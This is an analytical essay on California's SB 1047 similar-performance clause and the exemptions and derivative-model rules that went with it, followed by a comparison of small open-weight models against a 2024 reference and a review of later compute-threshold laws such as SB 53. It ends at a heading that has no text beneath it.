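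Because the reference was frozen, the performance test covered every model at or above the 2024 level, so that last condition always compared a model with a world that had only weaker ones. If by 2028 anyone could download a dozen models able to help with a certain cyberattack, the comparison would leave them out because they would all be covered models, and the same ability in a thirteenth model would still count as hazardous. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and supported the bill, proposed comparing only with a world without unsafe models. The June text made a similar change.

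The drafts capped the civil penalty at 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. The maximum penalty therefore fell as the clause came to cover cheaper models. It would be $10 million and then $30 million for a model that cost $100 million, but $1,000 and then $3,000 for one that cost $10,000. A court could also award damages or order the model shut down, neither of which depended on the model's cost.

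### The limited duty exemption

A developer was exempt from most of these duties for a covered model if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one. In February the drafters called this a "positive safety determination" and required every developer of a covered model to find out, before training, whether it could make one. On 16 April they renamed it the "limited duty exemption" and made the inquiry optional, so a developer could carry out the duties instead.

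A developer claiming the exemption had to allow a margin for safety and for modifications after training, including fine-tuning, access to tools and the removal of safeguards. A developer therefore could not qualify by training a dangerous model to refuse dangerous requests. The margin could be large, because cheap refinements after pretraining can greatly improve a model.

A developer could claim an exemption after training, based on its tests, or before training, by comparing the planned model with another. The planned model had to be weaker than the other model on every relevant benchmark and have no greater general capability. The other model could be already exempt, or one outside the bill that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities".

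Developers whose models were covered by the performance test could rarely win an exemption through comparison with a model outside the bill, because their models matched the 2024 reference and any model outside the bill was by definition weaker. That comparison could help the developer of a model that was trained with more than 10^26 operations but was still weak, for instance because it did only one narrow task. Other developers had to compare their model with a stronger one that was already exempt.

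This meant that the performance level below which models were exempt could rise. If a leading company paid to test a model well above the 2024 level and found nothing hazardous, the model would be exempt, and anyone planning a weaker model could cite it to claim an exemption too. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who supported the bill, expected that only about three organisations at a time would have to justify an exemption without citing an earlier model. If so, the widening of the performance test would have mattered little to the developers behind them. But if the leading company found a hazardous capability, the exemption would stop below that level, and smaller developers who reached it later would face the full duties.

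The comparison was also strict. If a model has a 95 percent chance of scoring lower than an exempt model on each of ten independent benchmarks, it has only about a 60 percent chance of scoring lower on all ten. The problem is milder in practice because real benchmark scores are correlated, but Greenblatt still thought the requirement was too sensitive to noise and suggested relaxing it.

General benchmarks could also understate a model's danger. A model could be weaker than an exempt one on all of them and still be better at designing pathogens, if its developer had trained it for that. The bill partly addressed this by treating an exemption as unreasonable, and so no defence, if the developer had ignored a foreseeable risk. But it counted a risk as foreseeable only if another developer of a comparable model or an official or standards body had already identified it.

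### Derivative models

The duties fell only on whoever trained the original model, even when other people made derivative models from it. Derivative models included copies of a model, modified or not, and models combined with other software. The original developer had to guard against critical harm from derivative models and set reasonable requirements for the people who made them.

The definition of a derivative model set no limit on how much the original could be modified. Mowshowitz gave the example of a company that takes a 400-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from Meta and trains it with another 10^27 operations until it reaches the level of a future GPT-5. The result would arguably still be a derivative model, so the company that did nearly all the work would have no duties and Meta might be responsible for the outcome. AI researcher Quintin Pope pointed out that somebody could do this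 to any open model, however harmless. Another critic added that the same reasoning might stop a developer from releasing even untrained parameters.

Mowshowitz and Greenblatt both proposed a cap on the additional training, and the June text adopted one. A model fine-tuned with more than 25 percent of the original training compute no longer counted as derivative. This solved the Llama problem but didn't settle how to treat distillation. A distilled model can have entirely new parameters, so it is hard to call it a copy. But the spring drafts expressly excluded only "entirely independently trained" models from the derivative category, and a model that learned from another model's outputs hardly fits that description.

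### A hobbyist's model under the April text

For somebody who trains models at home, the result depended on where the model came from and on what larger developers had already done.

| What the hobbyist does | Covered? | Duties and paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads a model and runs or lightly fine-tunes it | Derivative model | None for the hobbyist |
| Trains a model from scratch that nobody would expect to match the reference | No | None |
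| Trains a model expected to match the reference when a stronger model is already exempt | Yes, but exempt | A certificate before training, perhaps a fee, and reports of safety incidents |
| Trains a model expected to match the reference when no stronger model is exempt | Yes | Full duties, unless tests after training show that the model qualifies for exemption |

Most hobbyists would have stayed in the first two rows of the table for a long time, because progress in training from scratch on public text is slow. Distillation could have moved them into the lower half much sooner if a court had treated the distilled model as independently trained and its small amount of compute as "sufficiently large".

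A hobbyist might plan such a model in 2028 and know of a stronger one that is exempt. She would have to certify to the Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury, that her model would be weaker on every relevant benchmark, and explain why. The division could charge a fee for the submission. It would have no duty to publish a register of exempt models, so she would have to learn the other model's status from its developer. After certifying, she would need no protocol, annual certificate or special security, and she could publish the parameters. She would still have to report certain safety incidents within 72 hours and, if she sold access to the model, publish a price list.

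If the finished model performed better than its developer had predicted, the developer had 30 days from the end of training to report the error and had to stop operating the model until it met the bill's full duties. The bill treated an honest mistake of this kind as compliance.

If nobody has an exemption at that level, her situation is much worse. She would need company-level security and a written protocol before training, and afterward she would have to pay for tests in which outside experts try to draw out dangerous abilities. In practice, she could not publish the parameters of a model with a hazardous capability, because she could not stop people from misusing the copies. The shutdown duty would not prevent publication, because it applied only to machines in her possession or control.

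### How good is a 10^26 model of 2024?

The performance test referred to "an artificial intelligence model" trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, without requiring that the model be trained well. If a company had used that much compute to train a model no better than GPT-3.5, then on a literal reading, every later model that matched it would have been a covered model.

Mowshowitz thought the clause naturally meant the performance one would expect from a state-of-the-art training run of 10^26 operations. He argued that the test could not depend on a particular model, because it had to work even if nobody trained one that large in 2024, and that no sensible person would let a single failure lower the standard for everyone. But he admitted that the text was technically ambiguous and asked for a clarification. Greenblatt proposed using the best performance that anyone could achieve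 with 10^26 operations and the methods of 2024 as the reference. The text of 16 May still had the old wording.

If the reference model performed only as well as a good model trained with a tenth of the compute, then at g = 3 the clause would cover each smaller size of model about 2.1 years earlier.

Greenblatt's wording removes the risk of an absurdly low standard, but it makes the reference model hypothetical. Someone would have to estimate how well the best methods of 2024, including those that companies kept secret, would have worked at that scale. That would be easier soon after 2024 than a decade later, when the clause would extend to the smallest developers.

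### The argument over the clause

A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the definition at the April hearing. It said there was "little to no certainty as to what this translates to in practice" and predicted that the thresholds "will become obsolete within a year". It also complained that the definition equated size with risk, and so burdened responsible developers of strong models and missed "small but malicious models".

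The complaint about uncertainty was fair, and the committee largely agreed with it. The prediction of obsolescence applies better to the compute test, since the performance test was meant to keep the bill up to date without another amendment. The performance test also covered small models if they performed well enough. But it missed models that were weak in general and dangerous at one task, and no choice of general benchmarks would have fixed that.

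Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, called the clause anticompetitive. He thought it existed to prevent a company that matched the leaders with a smaller model from having lower compliance costs. Mowshowitz replied that the aim was to make capable models safe, and that lawmakers had picked 10^26 operations only because it was the best available sign of capability. He expected compliance to cost a small fraction of what developers spent on compute.

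His point about purpose is persuasive, but his point about cost weakens over time. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page published in support of the bill, also stated that covered models, including those with similar capabilities, would cost over $100 million to train. That was roughly true in 2024, but in the four-year example the cost of matching the reference falls to $430,000 by the end of 2028. A security programme and a set of expert tests cost much the same whatever the size of the model, so without an exemption, compliance could cost more than training.

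Greenblatt wanted to delete the performance test and keep only the 10^26 threshold, because a single number would be simpler and would frighten developers less. He also distrusted benchmarks, since developers can often raise their scores without making a model more capable in general, and he foresaw disputes over which models were covered. Finally, he wanted covered models to be reliably expensive. Compute per dollar grows more slowly and more predictably than algorithmic efficiency, so a plain threshold would keep small developers outside the bill for much longer. He acknowledged that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day have hazardous capabilities and not be covered, but he thought the tradeoff was reasonable.

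Mowshowitz preferred to keep the clause and let the exemption deal with any harmless models it caught. He thought it was well drafted in one respect, because it was based on general performance and a high score on a single benchmark would not bring a model in. He accepted that its breadth could become a reasonable concern within a few years. By 2027, he wrote, small models might reach the level he expected of GPT-5, and perhaps nobody could claim an exemption for them in good faith. But he argued that this would mean nobody could show the models were safe without precautions, and that a smaller training run would not change what they could do.

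His defence therefore depended on developers of harmless models being able to get the exemption, which several people doubted. Jessica Taylor, another AI researcher, thought the requirements were so strict that legislators would do better to drop the bill or ban the training of covered models outright. The open-source developer Jeremy Howard had warned that the definition of a covered model might make criminals of well-meaning developers. In June, Howard's *The definition of 'Artificial Intelligence' in SB 1047* (2024) made a wider objection: "No one can ever reasonably guarantee the safety of a model" before somebody has built it into a system. He wanted the law to regulate those systems instead. He conceded that this would prevent only accidents, not deliberate misuse, but he saw no way to release large models openly and also control who used them.

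Howard's statement is too strong for weak models. Mowshowitz believed he could already give reasonable assurance that every public model of early 2024, including GPT-4, lacked hazardous capabilities, even if users removed all the safeguards. Howard's statement is more convincing for models close to having such capabilities, since a new tool or a cheap round of fine-tuning might be enough to add them. Greenblatt supported the bill but said he would oppose it if the state were likely to challenge exemptions for models about as capable as GPT-4.

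Critics also worried that developers could go to prison for mistakes on the exemption certificate. Mowshowitz answered that perjury requires a deliberate lie and that prosecutors very rarely charge it. One of his readers replied that prosecutors can reserve a rarely charged offence for people they want to punish for other reasons. The rule on honest mistakes gave a hobbyist some protection, but she would still have had to sign a prediction about a model that didn't exist yet.

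On 5 June, legislators replaced the clause's performance test with a rule based on compute and cost. Later that month, a California Assembly committee proposed eliminating the exemption too. Greenblatt regretted its removal because he thought it would make compliance more expensive without improving safety, since a developer behind the frontier could no longer claim exemption before training.

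## Which small open-weight models now match a 10^26 model of 2024

SB 1047's similar-performance clause never became law, but one can still apply it to real models. Which models it would cover depends on how capable one assumes a 10^26 model of 2024 was. If the standard is Meta's largest model of that year, then by December 2024 the clause would have covered a Microsoft model small enough to fit on a gaming computer. If the standard is the best model anyone could have trained with 2024's methods, a model of that size probably didn't reach it until 2026.

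### Choosing stand-ins for the reference

Epoch AI lists scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) beside estimates of training compute. It set the scale arbitrarily, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading Anthropic model of mid-2024, a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. There are three obvious candidates for the reference model.

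| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129.0 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139.1 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 137.6 |

None of the candidate reference models fits the clause exactly. Llama 3.1 405B came out in 2024 but used less than half of the 10^26 operations. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 used more than three times that threshold and came out a few weeks after the year ended. They also performed poorly for their compute, given that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 141.8 with an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 operations. The compute figures are uncertain too, as Epoch AI put GPT-4.5 at only 2.1 × 10^26 operations in October 2025.

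Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute within a model family, so the Llama 3.1 scores give a rough estimate of what Meta would have reached with 10^26 operations. The models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters score 115.1, 125.4 and 129.0. A tenfold increase in compute adds about 9 points across the whole family, but only about 5 between the two largest models. Extending these two rates to 10^26 operations gives a score of about 131 to 133.

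Ryan Greenblatt's proposed wording sets a much higher standard, the best performance that 2024 methods could produce. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025, so it must have developed most of the methods in 2024. R1 was trained with 3.5 × 10^24 operations and scored 139.7. By the same calculation, an R1-style model trained with 10^26 operations would score 147 to 153, close to GPT-5. This is a long extrapolation, and its slope comes from another company's models. Depending on the wording, the reference could reasonably lie anywhere from 129 to about 150, a range of about 20 points, which is as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

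### The models that reach each level

The table lists open-weight models that reached one of these levels with unusually little compute or on unusually modest hardware. The last column gives the highest reference under which the clause would have covered the model.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Hardware to run it | ECI | Covered if the reference is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
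| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | Dec 2024 | 9.3 × 10^23 | 15 billion | Gaming GPU | 131.0 | Llama 3.1 405B |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 671 billion | Multi-GPU server | 139.7 | Grok 3 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | About 1 trillion | Multi-GPU server | 140.4 | Grok 3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 (Alibaba) | July 2025 | At least 8 × 10^23 | 31 billion | Gaming GPU | No score | GPT-4.5, probably |
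| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | Aug 2025 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 22 billion | Gaming GPU | No score | Llama 3.1 405B, probably |
| Qwen3.5 35B A3B (Alibaba) | Feb 2026 | Perhaps 8 × 10^23 | 35 billion | Gaming GPU, if compressed | 144.1 | Grok 3 |
| Qwen3.6 27B (Alibaba) | Spring 2026 | Unknown | 27 billion | Gaming GPU or laptop, if compressed | No score | GPT-5 level, probably |
| K2 Horizon 7B (MBZUAI) | Sept 2026 | Unknown | 7 billion | Phone | No score | Grok 3, probably |

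Phi-4 matched Llama 3.1 405B within five months, using about a fortieth of the compute. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap almost entirely, so they don't show that Phi-4 is better, but the clause required only "similar or greater" performance, and a tie is enough. Phi-4 is a borderline case when compared with the estimated score of 131 to 133 for a Llama model trained with 10^26 operations. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger open-weight model from the same month, scored 133.0 with 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

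R1 matched Grok 3 with a hundredth of its compute and came out four weeks earlier. R1 used about 29 times less compute than 10^26 operations. It came out less than a month after the end of 2024, and even a tenfold yearly gain in training efficiency would have produced almost none of that reduction in so short a time. Most of the reduction reflects how weak Grok 3 was for its compute. If a court had accepted Grok 3 or GPT-4.5 as a typical 10^26 model, the clause would almost immediately have covered models trained with a few percent of the compute.

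Among the models in the table whose training compute is known, gpt-oss-20b used the least. It has no ECI score, but Epoch AI compared small open models with leading closed ones on other tests in August 2025. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, gpt-oss-20b scored 62 percent and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54. It also led by 49 to 29 on the Artificial Analysis index, but trailed by one point on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Since Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks just above Llama 3.1 405B on the ECI, gpt-oss-20b probably matches or exceeds Llama 3.1 405B too. These mixed results would not have exempted it from SB 1047's February text.

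The case for Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 is similar. It equalled or beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on all three tests, and GPT-4.1 has almost the same ECI score as GPT-4.5. This suggests that a model able to run on a gaming GPU first reached GPT-4.5's level in July 2025, half a year before Qwen3.5 35B A3B passed both GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 on the ECI itself.

It is harder to tell whether small models have reached the level of GPT-5. In the April 2026 comparison by Artificial Analysis, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, with 42 points each, and Google's Gemma 4 31B matched the low setting at 39. A month later, *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* put Qwen3.6 27B about four points above Qwen3.5 27B on the same index. On the ECI, though, Qwen3.5 35B A3B is six points behind GPT-5, so a regulator could defend either conclusion by choosing the index. The two indexes weight skills differently,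 and the skills of small models are uneven. Qwen3.5 27B, for example, beat GPT-5 (medium) by 55 to 46 on agentic tasks, despite its weakness in factual knowledge.

Later releases strengthen the case for coverage. *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF*, a page that accompanies one of the newer models, reports a GPQA Diamond score of 90.5 percent for Qwen3.8 27B, against the 85 percent that Epoch AI recorded for GPT-5. The tests may have differed in their details. But Qwen3.8 27B also leads Gemma 4 31B by 303 to 254 on the new scale in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*. Gemma 4 31B had already tied with GPT-5's low setting, so a model that far ahead of it has very likely passed GPT-5's higher settings too.

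K2 Horizon 7B scores 263 on the same scale, level with Qwen3.6 35B A3B at 261. Qwen3.6 35B A3B is the successor to the Qwen3.5 model that beat Grok 3, so K2 Horizon 7B would probably beat Grok 3 too. According to tbreak, a technology news site, its makers designed it for phones. Its training compute can only be guessed. By the usual approximation, each trillion tokens of training text takes 4.2 × 10^22 operations, so 10 to 30 trillion tokens would take between 4 × 10^23 and 1.3 × 10^24.

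A model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to train. Qwen3.6 27B has a twenty-fifth as many parameters as R1, but it uses all of them for every token. If Alibaba trained it on 20 trillion tokens, the training took about 3.2 × 10^24 operations, roughly as many as R1's. Compressed to about four bits per parameter, the model occupies 15 GB. Compression can make a model somewhat worse, and Qwen's published scores come from the full version. SB 1047 did not specify which version a developer should test.

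Distilled models complicate the count further. DeepSeek made one by training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on R1's outputs. It scored 136.4 in the October 2025 edition of the ECI, matching GPT-4.5, while Meta's own versions of the model scored 126 and 128. But because it is a modified copy of Meta's model, under the spring text it would probably have counted as a derivative, leaving the duties with Meta, which had no part in the improvement.

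### How far open models trail the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming GPU, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. Phi-4 passed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's GPQA score after six months, and LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B came within a point of OpenAI's o1 after seven. Epoch AI warned that the lag in real use might be somewhat longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

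The gap to the best closed models is smaller when open-weight models of any size are counted. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. By May 2026, it put the lag at four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described this as a slight widening.

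Tests of narrower skills show longer delays. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts the delay at about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly and six to seven months for cyberattack skills, both in findings from autumn 2026. The delay in cyberattack skills matters more for a law like SB 1047, which addresses cyberattacks. GLM-5.3, the open-weight model with the best cyber score, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each.

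Open-weight models appear to trail closed ones by nearly twice as long on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't study in advance, as on public ones. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model passing it. For recent open models, the delay was roughly four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones. Flaws in the testing may explain part of the difference. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower the scores. Closed models may also have had an unfair advantage on two or three of the private tests. But the larger cause is probably that open developers train their models to do well on the public tests.

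Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, also criticizes the ECI for testing programming with a simple loop and a fixed budget of tokens, whereas developers now train their models to work inside elaborate coding tools. A clause that mentions only "performance" doesn't specify which setting to use either, and a model might match the reference in one but not the other.

With a frozen reference, the wider gap only delays coverage. If the best open models trail by ten months, they reached the frontier of late 2024 around October 2025. For models that fit on a gaming GPU, doubling Epoch's upper figure of 12 months gives a two-year lag, so they would reach that frontier in December 2026. A regulator who trusted only private benchmarks would therefore have had perhaps a year longer before the clause covered models that people run at home.

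### Who trained them

Every developer in the table of matching models is a company or a well-funded institute. Microsoft, OpenAI and Alibaba are among the largest technology companies in the world, and DeepSeek and Moonshot are leading Chinese AI laboratories. K2 Horizon comes from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, which released it as a set of six models with up to 375 billion parameters and published the training data and code along with the weights (MBZUAI, 2026).

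Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)*, which ranks models with at most 4 billion parameters, includes lesser-known developers such as OpenBMB, Nanbeige and AI9Stars alongside IBM, Nvidia and LG. Another K2 Horizon model, with 3.7 billion parameters, leads the list with 242 points, not far below Gemma 4 31B. Small models like these increasingly get their ability from bigger ones. According to MBZUAI's *K2 Horizon 0.9B GGUF*, the university trained the smallest K2 Horizon model by distillation from several teacher models, each specialized in its own area.

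At the price used in the four-year example, $1 for 10^18 operations, the final training run would have cost roughly $550,000 for gpt-oss-20b, $930,000 for Phi-4 and $3 million to $3.5 million for Kimi K2 and R1. These estimates exclude salaries, failed experiments, data preparation and the training of any teacher model. Even so, they are far below the $100 million that supporters of SB 1047 expected a covered model to cost. A start-up could afford such a run, but very few individuals could.

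Small groups have had more success with models that others had already trained. In January 2025, researchers at Stanford, the University of Washington and two other organisations released s1-32B, a fine-tuned version of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba. The original Qwen model scored 47 percent on GPQA Diamond. The first version of s1-32B scored 59.6 percent, and a February revision scored 63.6 percent, slightly above the 60 percent scored by the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Alibaba had used about 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train the original, which would cost $3.5 million at the example's price. Individuals also make large models easier to run. The programmer antirez compressed the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Flash to 80.8 GB, small enough for a laptop with 128 GB of memory. SB 1047 would probably have treated both s1-32B and the compressed DeepSeek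 model as derivative models.

Training from scratch on a small budget has produced much weaker models. The best-known early examples are GPT-J-6B (2021) and GPT-NeoX-20B (2022) from EleutherAI, a research collective started by volunteers. Epoch AI estimates that training them took 1.5 × 10^22 and 9.3 × 10^22 operations, respectively. At the example's price, that much compute costs $15,000 and $93,000, though it was more expensive at the time. Meta's LLaMA-7B (2023) used nearly three times as much compute as GPT-J-6B but scored 96.6 in the October 2025 edition of the ECI, more than 30 points below Llama 3.1 405B. Andrej Karpathy's $73 nanochat model, the cheapest well-documented case, only matches GPT-2.

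Better methods have since made each dollar go further, but estimates of how much differ so widely that a hobbyist could afford to match Phi-4 under some and not under others. If the compute needed has fallen tenfold a year, in line with Anson Ho's best guess, it would be 9.3 × 10^21 operations by the end of 2026, which would cost about $5,500 if prices also fell as in the example. At the 1.57-fold rate that Patel and Han measured in small runs on public text, it would still be about 3.8 × 10^23 operations and cost $220,000. Only a hobbyist who trains on the output of stronger models could probably come near the first figure.

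None of the open-weight models that demonstrably match Llama 3.1 405B came from a hobbyist. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis mostly test models from established developers, so they could have missed one, but the cost makes it unlikely that anyone has trained such a model alone and from scratch. A hobbyist may now be able to afford to make one by distilling a stronger model. So far, the clause would mainly have affected companies that give small models away, and hobbyists would have lost access to the models those companies decided not to release.

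## Laws and bills that use raw compute, cost or revenue instead

California's legislators removed the similar-performance clause from SB 1047 on 5 June 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models, and all three states now identify them by training compute alone. A compute threshold can cover one model and exclude another that performs similarly. For example, a threshold of 10^26 operations covers Grok 3 but not DeepSeek-R1, which matched Grok 3's performance with a hundredth of the compute.

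### From "or" to "and"

The bill now covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that much compute would cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Previously, meeting either the compute test or the performance test was enough. Because the bill used market prices, a company with its own cheap chips could not avoid coverage by showing that it had spent less. From 2026, the $100 million threshold would rise each year with California's consumer price index.

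Once 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million, the dollar condition alone determines which models the bill covers. Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, expected that to happen before the end of 2024. He cited rough estimates by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who put the cost at $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100 chips. At the $70 million estimate, a developer could use about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied.

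The four-year example, with g = 3 for algorithmic efficiency and h = 1.3 for compute per dollar, shows how coverage then shrinks. After n years, the smallest training run that the amended bill covers is

M(n) = 10^26 × h^n

Better methods also make each of those operations worth more. The compute that 2024 methods would have needed for the same performance is

E(n) = 10^26 × (g × h)^n

The table compares three rules by this second measure. Each figure is the number of operations it would take, at 2024 efficiency, to train the weakest well-trained model that the rule would cover.

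| End of year | Similar-performance clause | 10^26 operations alone | 10^26 operations and $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 2025 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 3.0 × 10^26 | 3.9 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 9.0 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^27 |
| 2027 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.7 × 10^27 | 5.9 × 10^27 |
| 2028 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 8.1 × 10^27 | 2.3 × 10^28 |

By the end of 2028, a developer could train a model equal to a 2024 model of 2.3 × 10^28 operations and still have no obligations under the amended bill. Better methods account for a factor of 81 and cheaper compute for only 2.9, so most of this weakening would also have occurred under a plain threshold of 10^26 operations. Inflation has little effect, since three yearly adjustments of 3 percent would raise the dollar threshold by about 9 percent. The assumed rate of efficiency growth matters far more. At Anson Ho's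 best guess of tenfold a year, the 2028 figure would be about 2.9 × 10^30 operations.

Mowshowitz objected to the change of direction: "Where the law previously strengthened over time, now it weakens further." He still hoped it would make little practical difference, because the largest models would soon cost far more than $100 million and a developer who spent only that much in 2026 would be behind the leaders. Under the spring text, such a developer could have claimed the limited duty exemption by citing a stronger exempt model, so the amendment would save it only some paperwork. He also thought the amendment refuted the claim that the bill threatened academics and small businesses.

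His reassurance holds only if the leaders' models turn out to be harmless. The spring and June texts differ most in the case that most worried the bill's supporters, in which a leading company finds that its new model could, for example, help someone attack a power grid. Under the spring text, the next developer to reach that model's level would have faced the full duties, however little it had spent. Under the June text, it would have faced none if its compute cost less than $100 million.

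### A power to revise that worked in one direction

Two weeks later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) proposed letting a regulator adjust the compute figure starting in 2027, since it could turn out to be too high or too low. With better data and designs, a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause a critical harm. Alternatively, models trained with 10^26 operations might prove harmless, and testing them rigorously would make little sense once models a thousand times larger existed. In that case, the committee wanted to avoid overwhelming the regulator.

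The committee also removed the limited duty exemption. It accepted the California Chamber of Commerce's complaint that developers had to judge a model's capabilities before the model existed, and it saw little reason to fully exempt some models from a bill that treated all models above the threshold as risky. This made the $100 million condition more important, because a small developer with a harmless model no longer had another way to avoid the bill's requirements.

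The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed in late August, required the state's Government Operations Agency to update the bill's compute figures by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, so that they applied to models posing a significant risk of critical harm. The agency had to consider how much compute had gone into models already found likely to cause such harm, along with federal thresholds and the views of academics, industry and open-source developers. A nine-member board, with one seat for the open-source community, had to approve the new figures. If the agency missed its deadline, the original figures would stay in force.

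The agency could not change the $100 million figure, however. The committee acknowledged that if 10^26 operations became cheaper and models of that size became dangerous, the Legislature might have to change it. At the example's prices, $100 million buys 1.7 × 10^26 operations at the end of 2026. Lowering the compute figure to 10^25 at that point would not have added any models, since every model below 1.7 × 10^26 would still have failed the cost condition. The agency could therefore narrow the bill's coverage by raising the compute figure, but it had no effective way to widen it.

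Under the final bill, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. Otherwise, the original developer remained responsible. The committee doubted that this was workable, because fine-tuning can change a model with very little compute. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, according to a leaked and possibly unreliable description. The company told customers that its models' behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples. The committee estimated that these examples contain roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one part in 65 million of GPT-4's reported training data.

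These definitions did not mention distillation. A distilled model with new parameters is neither a copy of the stronger model nor a fine-tuned version of it, so the bill would have covered it only if its own training exceeded both thresholds.

The final text also changed the definition of harm to exclude harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources "other than a covered model" or its derivatives. An open-weight model trained below the threshold would have been such a source. As such models improved, more of the information a criminal could get from a covered model would have counted as already public. The spring drafts had the opposite problem, since they did not count help from any model at the 2024 level, however common such models became.

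### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he said the main question was whether to regulate models by their cost and number of computations or by their actual risks. He thought a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He wrote that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous."

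The clause legislators had deleted in June would have addressed part of this objection, because it covered small models with strong general performance, though not the specialised ones Newsom mentioned.

But Newsom wanted more than a wider bill. He also complained that SB 1047 applied strict standards to the most basic functions whenever a large system performed them, and that it ignored whether anyone used a system in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, and he said that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself." The bill's fixed dollar figure was a poor fit for that demand. A frozen performance standard would have kept pace in one respect, because it would have covered models with a given capability even as they became cheaper to train, but it would also have created the uncertainty that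 industry had complained about in April.

### California's SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts on frontier models, and Senator Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, based on their recommendations. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) observed that states were turning from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

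California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The definition has no cost condition, so the threshold stays at 10^26 operations as compute gets cheaper. The middle column of the table above shows this case.

A developer's duties depend on its revenue. Anyone who trains a frontier model, whatever their revenue, must publish basic information about it on release, report serious safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing such risks and summarise its risk assessments.

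SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward, which developers use to teach models to reason) towards a model's total training compute. If a company pretrains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then uses 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the model exceeds the law's threshold of 10^26 operations, though neither stage would alone.

The rule is less clear when two developers share the work. Suppose one company releases a model after pretraining and another does the rest of the training. Training takes 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total, but the law defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to exceed the threshold. On the most natural reading, neither company qualifies, and nobody has duties for the model. The same wording exempts a hobbyist who fine-tunes an open-weight frontier model, since she has used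 almost no compute of her own.

SB 53's definition does not mention distillation. It counts the compute used for the original training run and for later changes to an existing model, but a distilled model with new parameters has its own original run. The distilled model's developer would therefore probably not have to count the compute used to train the stronger model. A company could then copy most of a frontier model's ability into a much smaller model that SB 53 does not cover.

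SB 53 avoids one weakness of the vetoed bill, because its category of catastrophic risk does not shrink as small models spread. The category excludes risks from information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the bill's term for any general-purpose model trained on broad data. Small models are foundation models too, so the exclusion does not cover information available only from them.

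### Who may redraw California's line

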